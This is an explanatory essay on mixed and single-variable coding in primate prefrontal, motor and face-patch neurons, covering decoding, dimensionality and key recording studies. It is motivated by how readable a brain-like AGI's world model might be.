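# Mixed and single-variable coding in primate cortex, and what it means for reading a brain-like AGI's world model

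## What does it mean for a neuron to mix variables or to code only one?

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on several features of a situation at once. For example, a neuron near the front of a monkey's brain may fire fastest when a particular picture is on the screen and a particular rule is in force, and slow down when either one changes. Other neurons seem to follow one feature and ignore the rest. Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about which kind carries the brain's knowledge of the world. More recently, many have studied the pattern of activity across hundreds of neurons at a time, where two variables can be distinguished even when every neuron mixes them.

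The question also matters for AI safety. Some researchers think that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) might use learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Such a brain-like AGI would have a world model, a learned model it uses to predict its surroundings and the results of its actions. To inspect that model, people would have to find particular variables in it, and how hard this is depends partly on whether each variable has its own unit or is spread across many.

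In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow made the classic case for single cells, which he called a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He proposed that what an animal perceives at a given moment corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a single word names. He had good reason to look at single cells, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had already found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that fired for edges at one orientation. As late as 1998, Parker and Newsome described neurons as the fundamental units of information processing in the brain. New tools then let researchers record many cells together, including electrode arrays, calcium imaging and thin many-channel probes called Neuropixels. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits these tools with the popularity of the population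 view. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, described populations as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions, though they acknowledged that the idea was a classic one. Two years later Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, judged only that it was "drawing level" with the single-neuron doctrine. The change met resistance, and Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of turning the cortex "into a bowl of porridge".

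### Rates, variables and conditions

Neurons signal to one another mainly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A fine electrode next to a cell picks up its spikes. The cell's firing rate is the number of spikes per second, usually averaged over many repetitions of the same trial, and it can't fall below zero.

Suppose a monkey sees a picture of a key or a cup while one of two rules applies. Under rule 0 it should press a lever for the cup, and under rule 1 for the key. The picture and the rule are task variables, which are properties of the situation that the experimenter varies or tracks. Here *a* is the picture (0 for the key, 1 for the cup) and *b* is the rule. Each combination of values is a condition, so the four conditions are 00, 10, 01 and 11, with the picture first.

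Much of the evidence on mixing comes from three parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead, in front of the areas that control movement, and supports planning, working memory and switching between rules. The inferotemporal cortex runs along the lower side of the temporal lobe, near the end of the pathway that turns visual input into recognised objects. The hippocampus is a curled structure deep inside the temporal lobe that animals need to form memories of events and find their way. The prefrontal and inferotemporal areas belong to the neocortex, a six-layered sheet, but the hippocampus does not. It evolved earlier and has simpler layers, so applying a result about hippocampal cells to the neocortex requires further evidence.

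How common single-variable neurons are depends a good deal on the brain region. Miller and Fusi (2013) thought strict specialisation was more evident in primary sensory and motor areas, and for exceptionally important information such as faces, than in higher cortex. Tye and colleagues place cells that code only one variable mostly where signals arrive from the senses or leave for the muscles.

### Three kinds of selectivity

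With two binary variables, one formula fits the average rate *r* of any neuron exactly:

*r* = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*ab*

With four conditions and four coefficients, some choice of coefficients always fits. β₀ is the baseline rate, and the other three determine the neuron's type.

- Pure selectivity: the rate depends on one variable only. Either β₁ or β₂ differs from zero, and β₃ is zero.
- Linear mixed selectivity: the rate is a weighted sum of separate responses to several variables. β₁ and β₂ both differ from zero, and β₃ is zero.
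- Nonlinear mixed selectivity: the rate depends on combinations of variables in a way that no such sum can reproduce. β₃ differs from zero.

A quick way to test for nonlinearity without regression is to compare the change in a neuron's firing rate when the cup replaces the key under rule 0 with the change under rule 1. If the two changes are equal, the mixing is linear. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a study of mice that had to compare a remembered cue with a new one, applies this test to four types of trial. The changes were far from equal in the mixed cells, which were on average about six times as active on one trial type as on the others.

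A simple neuron can mix variables nonlinearly. Tye and colleagues describe one that adds an input for the cue to an input for the context and fires only when the sum exceeds a threshold. In the lever task, if the sum is *a* + *b* and the threshold is 1, the neuron fires only in condition 11, and its rate is exactly *ab*. Since real neurons have thresholds, we should expect a brain to contain some cells of this kind.

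How a recorded neuron is classified can depend on the size of the experiment and the scale used for firing rates. Rates vary from trial to trial, so experimenters test whether each coefficient differs significantly from zero. Tye and colleagues add that the product term should improve predictions on trials left out of the fit. In a small experiment, a weakly mixed neuron can look pure because its weak response to the second variable doesn't reach significance. The choice of scale can change whether the mixing is linear. For example, a cell might fire at 5, 10, 10 and 20 spikes per second in the four conditions. The cup adds 5 spikes per second under one rule and 10 under the other, so the mixing is nonlinear. On a logarithmic scale, the same cell's mixing is linear because the cup doubles the rate under both rules.

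The labels also depend on the experimenter's list of variables. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron is mixed if the list treats written and spoken praise as separate variables, but pure if the list contains only the total amount of praise. Neither description is wrong. A claim that a neuron "codes one variable" is therefore always relative to a particular set of variables, so it matters how the experimenters chose that set.

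### The same square, turned

We can represent the joint activity of a group of neurons as a point in an activity space, which has one axis per neuron. The point's position on each axis is that neuron's firing rate at a given moment. Two neurons give a plane, and a thousand give a thousand-dimensional space, where distances and angles still work as usual. Averaging the rates over trials gives one point for each condition.

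Here are three small populations that could all serve the monkey in the lever task. One unit might stand for 10 spikes per second.

| Condition | Population 1: *a*, *b* | Population 2: (*a* + *b*)/√2, (*b* − *a*)/√2 + 0.71 | Population 3: *a*, *b*, *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (key, rule 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0.71 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10 (cup, rule 0) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 01 (key, rule 1) | 0, 1 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0, 1, 0 |
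| 11 (cup, rule 1) | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0.71 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both neurons in population 1 are pure, and the four conditions form a square with sides of length 1. Both neurons in population 2 are linearly mixed, but the conditions form a square of the same size, rotated by 45 degrees and shifted along one axis. (The second neuron has a baseline of 0.71 because its rate would otherwise be negative in condition 10.) In both populations, changing only the picture or only the rule moves the point by 1, and changing both moves it by 1.41.

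A linear decoder is the usual stand-in for a downstream cell that reads a population. It multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To report the picture from population 1, a decoder uses only neuron 1. For population 2, it gives the two neurons opposite weights, because the picture is the cup exactly when neuron 1 fires faster than neuron 2. The rule is just as easy to decode from population 2, since it is 1 exactly when the two rates add up to more than 1.41. In general, rotating the decoder's weights along with the square gives the same outputs, so anything a linear decoder can do with population 1, another can do equally well with population 2.

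Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that the responses of individual neurons determine the geometry, meaning the set of distances between all pairs of conditions. Different sets of responses can share the same geometry, because a rotation replaces each neuron's response profile with a blend of the old ones without changing any distance. They add that equal geometry guarantees equal decoding if the noise is equally strong in every direction and the same for every stimulus. Real neurons don't meet this condition, since their spike counts usually vary more at higher rates. So populations 1 and 2, which are exactly equivalent in theory, would be only approximately equivalent in a brain.

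The two populations differ in ways that the distances don't capture. Population 2 fires more, with its two rates adding up to 1.41 on average, compared with 1 for population 1. This agrees with the remark by Tye and colleagues that pure cells use less energy when rates have to be positive. Losing neuron 1 of population 1 removes all information about the picture and none about the rule, while losing neuron 1 of population 2 leaves partial information about both. An experimenter with a single electrode would also find population 1 far easier to understand. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) says that the activity of a single mixed neuron means nothing by itself. That is a little too strong for this example, because neuron 1 of population 2 is silent only in condition 00 and fires at 1.41 only in condition 11. Only its middle rate of 0.71 is ambiguous, between the cup under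 rule 0 and the key under rule 1.

Population 2 may look mixed only because of how we chose the variables. If we call *a* + *b* one variable and *b* − *a* another, each of its neurons codes only one variable. Tye and colleagues partly rule out this relabelling by defining mixing over statistically independent variables. These two aren't independent, because *b* − *a* has to be 0 whenever *a* + *b* is 0 or 2. But the definition doesn't rule out relabelling for some continuous variables. If *a* and *b* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent, so we can't tell from statistics alone which pair is the real one.

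### What the product neuron adds

A decoder may have to do more than report one variable. It might have to respond in any chosen subset of the four conditions. Each condition can carry the label "respond" or "stay silent", which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. With populations 1 and 2, a linear decoder can realise 14 of them:

- the two that treat all conditions alike
- the four that pick out a single condition
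- the four that leave out a single condition
- the four that split the square along a side, by picture or by rule

The remaining two are exclusive-or (respond when *a* and *b* differ) and its complement (respond when they match). The monkey needs exclusive-or because it should press for the cup under rule 0 and for the key under rule 1.

The proof is short. Conditions 10 and 01 sit at opposite corners of the square, and so do 00 and 11. The two diagonals cross at the centre. If the decoder's weighted sum is above the threshold at both 10 and 01, it is above the threshold at the centre, which is their midpoint. If it is below the threshold at both 00 and 11, it is below the threshold at the centre. It can't be both. The argument makes no mention of the axes, so turning the square doesn't help. (Tye and colleagues write that only one way of colouring the four points fails. They count a colouring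 and its complement as the same.)

Population 3 has one more neuron, with rate *ab*, which lifts condition 11 out of the plane and turns the flat square into a tetrahedron. The weights 1, 1 and −2 now give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four conditions, so a threshold of 0.5 yields exclusive-or. All 16 labellings are possible, for the same reason that the formula with four coefficients fits any neuron. A linearly mixed neuron would instead have only tilted the square. With pure neurons alone, the share of labellings that a linear decoder can realise shrinks quickly as variables are added. If each of three binary variables has its own pure neuron, the decoder can realise 104 of the 256 labellings. With four variables, it can realise 1,882 of 65,536, or under 3 per cent.

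The dimensionality of a population is the number of independent directions needed to describe its activity patterns across conditions. It is 2 for the square and 3 for the tetrahedron. Some counts add one for the figure's distance from the origin, so four conditions can reach 4. Fusi and colleagues use the lower count in their worked example and the higher one in their general formula, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if they use the same count. On the lower count, ten pictures and ten rules give at most 18 dimensions if all neurons are pure or linearly mixed, and up to 99 if they mix nonlinearly in enough different ways. The mixing has to vary between neurons because a thousand copies of the *ab* neuron add no more dimensions than one.

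Noise in real recordings inflates the count because it moves the points of a flat square slightly out of their plane. A decoder may then separate exclusive-or on one batch of trials but fail on the next. Fusi and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the labellings that a decoder still gets right on trials it was not trained on.

"Dimensionality" has other meanings too. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, warns that researchers who disagree over whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional are often measuring different things. His example is a recording of grid cells in rats, which are neurons that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. The space of recorded neurons had more than a hundred dimensions, but the activity mostly stayed within about six, and within those six it kept to a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut. All three numbers are correct, and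 the number given for the square and the tetrahedron is the second kind, which Perich calls embedding dimensionality.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do neurons mix variables?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Is the mixing nonlinear? Does each variable have its own direction in the population's activity, so that changing the variable moves the activity the same way whatever the other variables are doing? Is that direction the axis of a single neuron? The table adds a fourth population, in which each of four neurons fires in only one of four conditions.

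| Population | Nonlinear mixing? | Own direction for each variable? | Direction along a neuron's axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: *a*, *b* | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2: sum and difference | No | Yes | No |
| 3: *a*, *b*, *ab* | In one neuron of three | Roughly | Roughly |
| One neuron per condition | In every neuron | No | No |

Populations 1 and 2 both have a factorized geometry, in which the variables vary along different, roughly orthogonal directions. Only population 1 is also axis-aligned, meaning that each variable varies along the axis of a single neuron or of a separate group of neurons.

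In the population with one neuron per condition, a swap from key to cup under rule 0 silences one neuron and activates another. Under rule 1, the same swap involves two other neurons, so the two changes in population activity are at right angles. A linear decoder trained on all four conditions can still identify the picture, but one trained only under rule 0 will be at chance under rule 1.

Population 3 falls in between. Swapping the picture moves the activity along neuron 1's axis under rule 0, and along a line 45 degrees away from it under rule 1. If the *ab* neuron fired at only a tenth of its rate, the angle would shrink to about 6 degrees. The four points would still form a tetrahedron, though a very flat one, and without noise all 16 labellings would be possible. So a population can mix variables nonlinearly and still keep them in nearly separate directions. Noise would make exclusive-or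 hard to read from such a flat tetrahedron, so experimenters have to measure how much of each property a population has.

Several findings that researchers treat as conflicting concern different questions. The best-known recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex are evidence that neurons mix task variables nonlinearly. Recordings from face patches, regions of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects, concern whether single neurons line up with single features of a face. Experiments on abstract format test whether a decoder trained to read one variable in some conditions still works in conditions it never saw, which depends mostly on the directions in population activity that encode the variable. Two findings would contradict each other only if they made incompatible claims about the same neurons and the same variables, for example that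 each cell in a set follows one facial feature and that the same cells each respond to several.

By the rotation argument, Populations 1 and 2 have identical distances between conditions and support the same linear decoders, so neither distances nor decoding accuracy can distinguish them. To find out whether a code is axis-aligned, researchers have to examine the response profiles of individual neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the main way to measure activity across the healthy human brain, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point. It can therefore reveal a good deal about a code's geometry, but it can't show whether any single neuron codes only one variable.

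## Do prefrontal neurons mix task variables nonlinearly, and what does mixing buy?

The evidence for nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex comes largely from one data set, recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed these recordings in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They complained that physiologists often saw mixed cells but rarely analysed them because their responses looked disordered, and they asked what these cells might be good for.

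On each trial, the monkey saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order through a delay. The two objects were always different and came from a set of four, giving 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw a second sequence and had to signal whether it matched the first. In recall blocks, it had to look at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The three task variables were task type (recognition or recall), first object and second object, which together gave 12 × 2 = 24 conditions.

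Storing all this doesn't require mixing. One group of pure cells could hold the task type, another the first object and a third the second, so if the cells do mix these variables, the mixing needs some other explanation.

### Decoding a variable after removing the selectivity for it

Physiologists usually decide whether a cell responds differently to the two task types by comparing its average firing rate over all recall trials with its average over all recognition trials. Rigotti and colleagues call a difference between these averages classical selectivity. A cell with nonlinear mixed selectivity can carry information about the task type even when the two averages are equal, and Rigotti and colleagues devised a way to isolate that information.

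For example, an invented cell might fire at 4 spikes per second for sequence AB and 10 for sequence CD in recognition blocks, and at 12 for AB and 6 for CD in recall blocks. Its average rate over these two sequences is 7 in recognition and 9 in recall, so it has classical selectivity for the task type. Adding random spikes to the recognition trials, 2 per second on average, raises the recognition rates to 6 and 12. Both averages are then 9, and the usual test detects no preference for either task. But the cell still fires twice as fast for AB in recall as in recognition, and half as fast for CD.

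After treating the cells this way, Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the variable from the population, and this held for each task variable. They needed more cells to reach a given accuracy, as expected after removing part of the signal and adding noise to the rest. The remaining information must have been in the cells' responses to combinations of variables.

The task information isn't in a very convenient form, though. If every cell has the same average in both tasks, the centre of the 12 recall points in activity space coincides with the centre of the 12 recognition points. No threshold on a single weighted sum can then separate the two sets, just as no straight line can solve exclusive-or when the four conditions sit at the corners of a flat square. A readout can get round this with several linear decoders, each trained to pick out one condition, followed by a step that reports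 which task the winning condition belongs to. The problem is milder in an untreated brain, because many cells do have classical selectivity. So the result is best taken as a warning that a physiologist who discards every cell without a significant average preference also discards usable information.

### Counting what a linear decoder can do

The second analysis measures how many different jobs a simple readout could do with these cells. The procedure has four steps.

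1. Label each of the 24 conditions "respond" or "stay silent". There are 2²⁴ ways of doing this, or about 16.8 million.
2. For a given labelling, train a linear decoder on some of the trials and test it on the others. If it is accurate enough on the test trials, the labelling counts as implementable.
3. Estimate the number of implementable labellings, *N*c. Nobody has to try all 16.8 million, because the success rate in a random sample gives the proportion.
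4. Take the dimensionality to be *d* = log₂ *N*c.

*d* is a logarithm because each condition that a decoder can label freely doubles the number of possible labellings. If all 24 conditions can be labelled freely, *N*c is 2²⁴ and *d* is 24, its highest possible value. Large enough populations of cells like those recorded came close to this maximum. Simulated populations of pure cells, each responding only to the task type, the first object or the second object, levelled off below it.

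The task type has two values and each object position has four, so pure cells can represent at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 independent directions, or 8 if we count the offset from the origin, as Fusi and colleagues do in their general formula. Adding linearly mixed cells doesn't raise this limit. Thomas Cover's theorem on how many ways a plane can divide a set of points then allows at most 781,312 labellings, under 5 per cent of the total.

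The same figures show that log₂ *N*c is a slightly misleading measure of dimensionality. The 8-dimensional population supports 781,312 labellings, which gives a value of 19.6. Even the flat square of four conditions gets log₂ 14 = 3.8 out of 4. The formula gives the true number of dimensions when the code is at its maximum but can overstate it when the code is lower, so a gap of four or five units near the top of the scale can separate a population that supports every labelling from one that supports a twentieth of them. Noisy cells and a strict criterion for success lower the values by an amount that depends on the criterion. Comparing recorded with simulated cells is therefore more informative than either value of *d* alone.

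The near-maximal value is less secure than it sounds because it depends on artificial cells. The recorded cells were too few and too noisy to show the maximum by themselves, so Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population with resampled neurons, made by exchanging the condition labels of recorded ones. A cell that preferred A followed by B could then also stand in for one that preferred C followed by D. The method assumes that the cortex contains such cells, which is reasonable for arbitrary objects, as it's hard to see why one pairing would have more cells than another. But this assumption also builds in some of the diversity that high dimensionality requires. If the real cells covered the combinations unevenly, with many cells for some sequences and hardly any for others, relabelling would even them out. The resampled population shows what a large population of cells like these could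 do, provided that the unrecorded ones are as varied as the method assumes.

The other problem is that the recordings were pseudo-simultaneous. The experimenters recorded the cells in different sessions, and the analysis combined trials of the same condition from different days as if they came from one brain at the same moment. This preserves each cell's average response to each condition but destroys any tendency of cells to rise and fall together from trial to trial. Such shared fluctuations can make a labelling harder to read if they push the activity towards the decoder's boundary, or easier if they push it along the boundary, and we can't tell which from these data. The data are fine for deciding whether cells mix nonlinearly, since that concerns averages, but they give only a rough idea of how accurately a downstream cell could read a labelling on a single trial.

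### Why a simple readout profits

Fusi and colleagues used these results to make a general argument about what mixing is for. They start from the finding that when a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons are involved. If each neuron took part in only one task, the animal would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks. Neurons must therefore take part in several tasks, and the question is what arrangement lets them do so without confusion.

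Neural activity can contain information without having it in a usable form. The retina contains everything an animal needs to recognise an object by sight, but extracting it takes the whole visual system. Fusi and colleagues therefore ask what a very simple reader, a linear decoder, could extract. Suppose a monkey that has learned the two-object task must now respond only to AB in recall and CD in recognition. If the population is high-dimensional, a downstream cell can learn this by changing its own input weights, so the animal can quickly learn tasks that nobody anticipated. If the population contains only pure cells, no set of weights will work, and the brain must first develop cells that detect the combinations.

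The strength of the argument depends on how simply downstream areas read prefrontal activity. Fusi and colleagues rightly call the linear decoder a conservative yardstick, but a downstream area with several layers of cells could form the combinations itself. Single-variable cells upstream would then limit the animal less than the counting argument suggests. Mixing helps most when the animal often faces new tasks and has few connections available for learning them.

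High dimensionality has a drawback. Extra dimensions give a decoder more chance patterns to fit, so it needs more training trials or less noise. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, one responding to sound from each side of the head. The task is to say which sound is louder. Only the difference between the two firing rates matters, but the rates also vary together a good deal from trial to trial. A decoder trained on six examples may fit chance patterns in this shared variation, set its boundary at a poor angle, and misclassify many later sounds. If the activity is first reduced to the difference between the two rates, six examples are enough.

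Generalization suffers for a related reason. In a code of maximal dimensionality whose conditions lie at random angles to one another, learning the right response to 23 conditions gives no information about the right response to the 24th, because a readout could give the 24th any label, whatever labels it gave the others. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the brain should discard variables that don't matter and expand those that do. Populations can also keep much of both flexibility and generalization if their activity has a suitable geometry.

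Fusi and colleagues caution that a simple task can't reveal a high-dimensional code, however many cells one records. Low measured dimensionality is therefore evidence against mixing only if the task allows for higher values. For example, if an experiment uses 27 reaching directions but every three neighbouring directions evoke practically the same activity, only about nine directions are distinct, so nine is about the highest dimensionality one could measure.

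### What training does to the mixing

If mixing exists to support complex tasks, we might expect training to increase it, and harder tasks to increase it more. We can't test this with the 2013 recordings because both monkeys already knew the task. *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings from before and after training.

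Six monkeys with no experimental experience first learned only to keep their eyes on a central point while stimuli appeared. Each trial showed one stimulus for half a second, then a blank delay of 1.5 seconds, a second stimulus and another delay. The stimuli were white squares at one of several locations in the spatial version and eight different shapes in the shape version. The monkeys got juice for fixating, regardless of which stimuli appeared. After training, some of the same monkeys had to remember the first stimulus and report whether the second matched it in location or in shape, by looking at a green or a blue target. Dang and colleagues then tested each cell for an interaction, the product term in the regression formula, between the stimulus (its location or shape) and whether it was a match. They counted any cell with a significant interaction as nonlinearly mixed.

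| Task and period | Nonlinearly mixed cells, before → after training | Dimensionality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, second stimulus | 6.2% → 12.3% | 5.7 → 10.3 |
| Spatial, delay after it | 2.8% → 6.2% | 3.3 → 6.3 |
| Shape, second stimulus | 5.8% → 6.7% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Shape, delay after it | 4.2% → 4.6% | 2.4 → 2.1 |

Training roughly doubled the share of nonlinearly mixed cells in the spatial task but left it unchanged in the shape task. In the shape task, the share of purely selective cells during the delay rose from 9.0 to 22.6 per cent. In the spatial task, the middle of the upper prefrontal surface changed most. The share of nonlinearly mixed cells there rose from 8.2 to 21.8 per cent, while purely selective cells became slightly rarer.

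These percentages are small. The significance threshold was 5 per cent, so about one cell in twenty would pass the test by luck even if no cell had an interaction. All the shape figures are near that level, as is the 6.2 per cent for location before training. Dang and colleagues conclude that untrained animals already have nonlinearly mixed cells. That may be right, but the evidence is weak outside the one region with 8.2 per cent. The increase to 12.3 per cent takes the figure well above chance, though it compares different cells, recorded months apart, from six monkeys before training and three after it.

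Mixing may not be the only cause of the rise in dimensionality for location. With eight locations and two match states, pure and linearly mixed cells could supply up to 9 dimensions (counting the offset), and the estimate for untrained monkeys was only 5.7. Dang and colleagues counted only dimensions that improved predictions on held-out trials, so stronger responses of any kind would make more dimensions detectable above the noise. Only the part of the rise above 9, to near 10, is a hint that the nonlinear cells added dimensions the others couldn't.

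Making the task more complex did not clearly increase nonlinear mixing. In a third task the monkeys had to remember both location and shape, which should favour cells that code combinations. For the same stimuli and the same neurons, 4.4 per cent were nonlinearly mixed in the combined task and 4.1 per cent in the shape task while the second stimulus was on the screen. In the delay, the figures were 5.9 and 4.6 per cent. Neither difference was significant. Whether a trained monkey was using the information also made little difference. When trained monkeys only watched the spatial stimuli, 9.3 per cent of cells were nonlinearly mixed, compared with 11.7 per cent of the same cells when they did the task. These results count against the idea that harder tasks simply recruit more mixing. They don't show that the prefrontal cortex lacks a high-dimensional code when a task needs one, because whether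 a stimulus matched and where it appeared give fewer combinations than the 24 conditions of the two-object task.

Learning can also reduce dimensionality. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques from the first session of a new task. The animals saw a colour and then a shape. Two of the four colour-shape pairs, blue then square and green then diamond, brought a reward, so only the exclusive-or of colour and shape predicted the outcome. The monkeys didn't have to respond, but they showed what they had learned by looking away early, which ended the trial, more often when no reward was coming.

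At first, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or from the population, and the selectivity of single cells resembled a random mixture of the three. By the last stage of learning, decoding of colour and shape had declined, while decoding of the exclusive-or had not. Wójcik and colleagues also varied the shape's width, which did not affect reward, and decoding of width declined too. Colour, shape and width give eight conditions, which can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways. Average decoding accuracy across these splits fell significantly over learning.

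This seems to be the opposite of the result for the spatial task, where trained monkeys had the higher dimensionality. The difference may come from what each task requires. A monkey comparing locations has to keep distinguishing eight of them, while a monkey waiting for juice can forget the colour and shape once it knows whether the juice is coming. On this reading, training keeps the distinctions that the task uses and lets the others fade, which is what Fusi and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. This would also explain the near-maximal dimensionality in the two-object task, where both objects, their order and the kind of response all mattered. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet followed the same cells through both kinds of task.

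In the exclusive-or task, a late-stage cell that responds only to the exclusive-or is nonlinearly mixed if the variables are colour and shape, but pure if the variable is "reward is coming". A population of such cells has only one dimension, however many cells it contains, so finding nonlinearly mixed cells in a recording doesn't show that the code is high-dimensional.

In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that models with fixed random connections only partly explain the mixture even in the two-object data, so chance alone did not produce it.

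### What goes wrong on error trials

In their 2013 study, Rigotti and colleagues found that the dimensionality of the population's activity predicted the monkeys' behaviour. Dimensionality collapsed on error trials, meaning that a linear decoder could implement far fewer labellings than on correct trials. The nonlinear part of the mixing accounted for the drop. The prefrontal cells still carried the identity of the objects the monkeys had seen, and a decoder could identify them about as well on error trials as on correct ones.

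If that holds up, it fits the idea that the rest of the brain needs the information in a high-dimensional format and makes mistakes without it. It would be hard to explain by saying that the monkey forgot the objects.

The study of mice that compared a remembered cue with a new one, another exclusive-or task, supports the same conclusion. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the mouse brain's midline that helps with navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the exclusive-or on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice made errors in between correct trials and responded about as quickly on both, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. The primary visual cortex showed a similar but smaller drop.

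In monkeys, by contrast, Dang and colleagues found that the interaction between location and match status did not differ in strength between correct and error trials of the spatial task, when they used equal numbers of trials for each cell. They also compared how cells responded to the same location when it came first and when it came second, and again the interaction did not differ between correct and error trials. In this second comparison, however, selectivity for location alone was stronger on error trials. The statistic for location selectivity averaged 2.59 on error trials and 1.86 on correct trials while the stimuli were on the screen. Dang and colleagues suggest that errors may happen when irrelevant spatial information takes up memory resources.

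Their null result is weak evidence against the collapse. Trained monkeys make few mistakes, and the analysis included some cells with only three error trials of a given kind. When correct trials were discarded to match the number of error trials, very little nonlinear mixing remained even when the animals succeeded, so it could hardly fall further on errors. The two studies also measured different things. A modest drop in mixing across many cells might not show up in each cell's interaction statistic but still remove a large number of labellings at the population level, because *N*c grows exponentially with dimensionality.

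None of these studies shows that the loss of mixing causes the mistakes. An inattentive or tired monkey might have weaker nonlinear responses and also choose badly, with neither causing the other. The objects' identity could still be decoded on error trials, which is evidence against general inattention, but inattention could weaken the fragile combination signals before the robust signals for single objects. A mistake may also begin elsewhere, for example with a misjudged rule, and then change prefrontal activity. To separate these possibilities, experimenters would have to weaken the nonlinear component directly, leave the responses to single variables intact, and see whether the animal makes the errors that the theory predicts. This is difficult because the same cells carry both signals.

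### Frontal, parietal and motor cortex in recent monkey studies

Nonlinear mixing is more common in some brain regions than in others. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, compared the two regions in macaques doing a working-memory task and found more nonlinearly mixed neurons in the prefrontal region, because more cells there became selective as the trial went on. Three monkey studies from 2025 used other tasks and found rather different kinds of mixing.

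In the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to direct gaze and attention, the mixing was partly nonlinear. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025), two monkeys did three tasks in each session. In two attention tasks they watched a cued spot for a change in brightness, and in a memory task they remembered a location and then looked there. The analysis separated directions in activity space that follow the task alone, the location alone or their interaction. One task direction distinguished the attention tasks from the memory task, and another distinguished the two attention tasks from each other. There was also an interaction component, so the way the population represented a location depended partly on the task.

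These recordings were mostly multi-unit activity, in which each electrode contact picks up spikes from several neurons at once. This is a bigger problem for claims of linear mixing than for claims of nonlinear mixing. A pure task cell and a pure location cell next to the same contact would look like one linearly mixed cell, but adding pure responses can't produce an interaction, so an interaction suggests that at least some of the neurons were themselves nonlinear. The order of the tasks is a bigger worry. The monkeys did the tasks in separate blocks, always with the memory task last, because they refused to go back to the others afterwards. Slow changes over a session, in the animal's motivation or in the electrode's position, could therefore be mistaken for effects of the memory task.

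Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025), in *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, recorded from the frontal eye field and the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal region that also helps choose where to look. Two monkeys searched for a target among eight items while ignoring one in a conspicuous colour. In the frontal eye field, 37 per cent of the units they tested fired less for the conspicuous item than for an ordinary distractor, and 14 per cent fired more. In the parietal area the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. Some units encoded the locations of both the target and the conspicuous distractor, and the population's directions for the two locations overlapped somewhat. Sapountzis and colleagues think this overlap may be how a salient object interferes with a search. A weighted sum of two responses is enough to produce such overlap, so this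 is evidence of mixed selectivity in both areas, but not specifically of the nonlinear kind.

The motor cortex had all the varieties. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, trained three monkeys to touch a target that either stood still or circled around the centre of a screen at one of two speeds in either direction. Motor cortex cells typically have a preferred direction, the direction of reach for which they fire fastest. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the target's motion did to this preference around the start of the movement, and found three effects:

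- In 26 to 62 per cent of cells, depending on the monkey, target motion added roughly the same amount to the rate for every reach direction. This is linear mixing.
- In 29 to 47 per cent, it changed the gain, which means that it multiplied the cell's response to reach direction while the preferred direction stayed the same.
- In 52 to 79 per cent, it shifted the preferred direction itself. This is nonlinear mixing.

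The percentages add up to more than 100 because many cells showed two or three of the effects. A change of gain is nonlinear in spikes per second but linear on a logarithmic scale. No change of scale makes a shift in preferred direction linear, because the order of the reaches by firing rate changes with the target's motion. So the shifts are the study's strongest evidence that single cells combine the two variables.

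The mixing limited how well a decoder worked across different kinds of target motion. In one monkey, Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to tell eight reach directions apart under one kind of motion and tested it under another. It got 55 per cent right when they switched between still and moving targets and 50 per cent between the two speeds, but only 26 per cent between clockwise and anticlockwise motion, where chance is 12.5 per cent. A decoder that didn't know which way the target was turning would often get the reach direction wrong, even though the motor cortex represents the reach more strongly than any other variable.

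## Does each face-patch neuron code one interpretable feature of a face?

In the prefrontal and motor studies, the experimenters chose a few variables in advance and asked how cells combined them. The variables of a face are harder to list. Nose width, jaw shape, age and skin tone are all candidates, and many of them vary together. Researchers who study the macaque face patches have therefore had to find good coordinates for faces as well as test whether single cells align with them. Their results include the best-known evidence that neurons in higher cortex each follow one interpretable variable.

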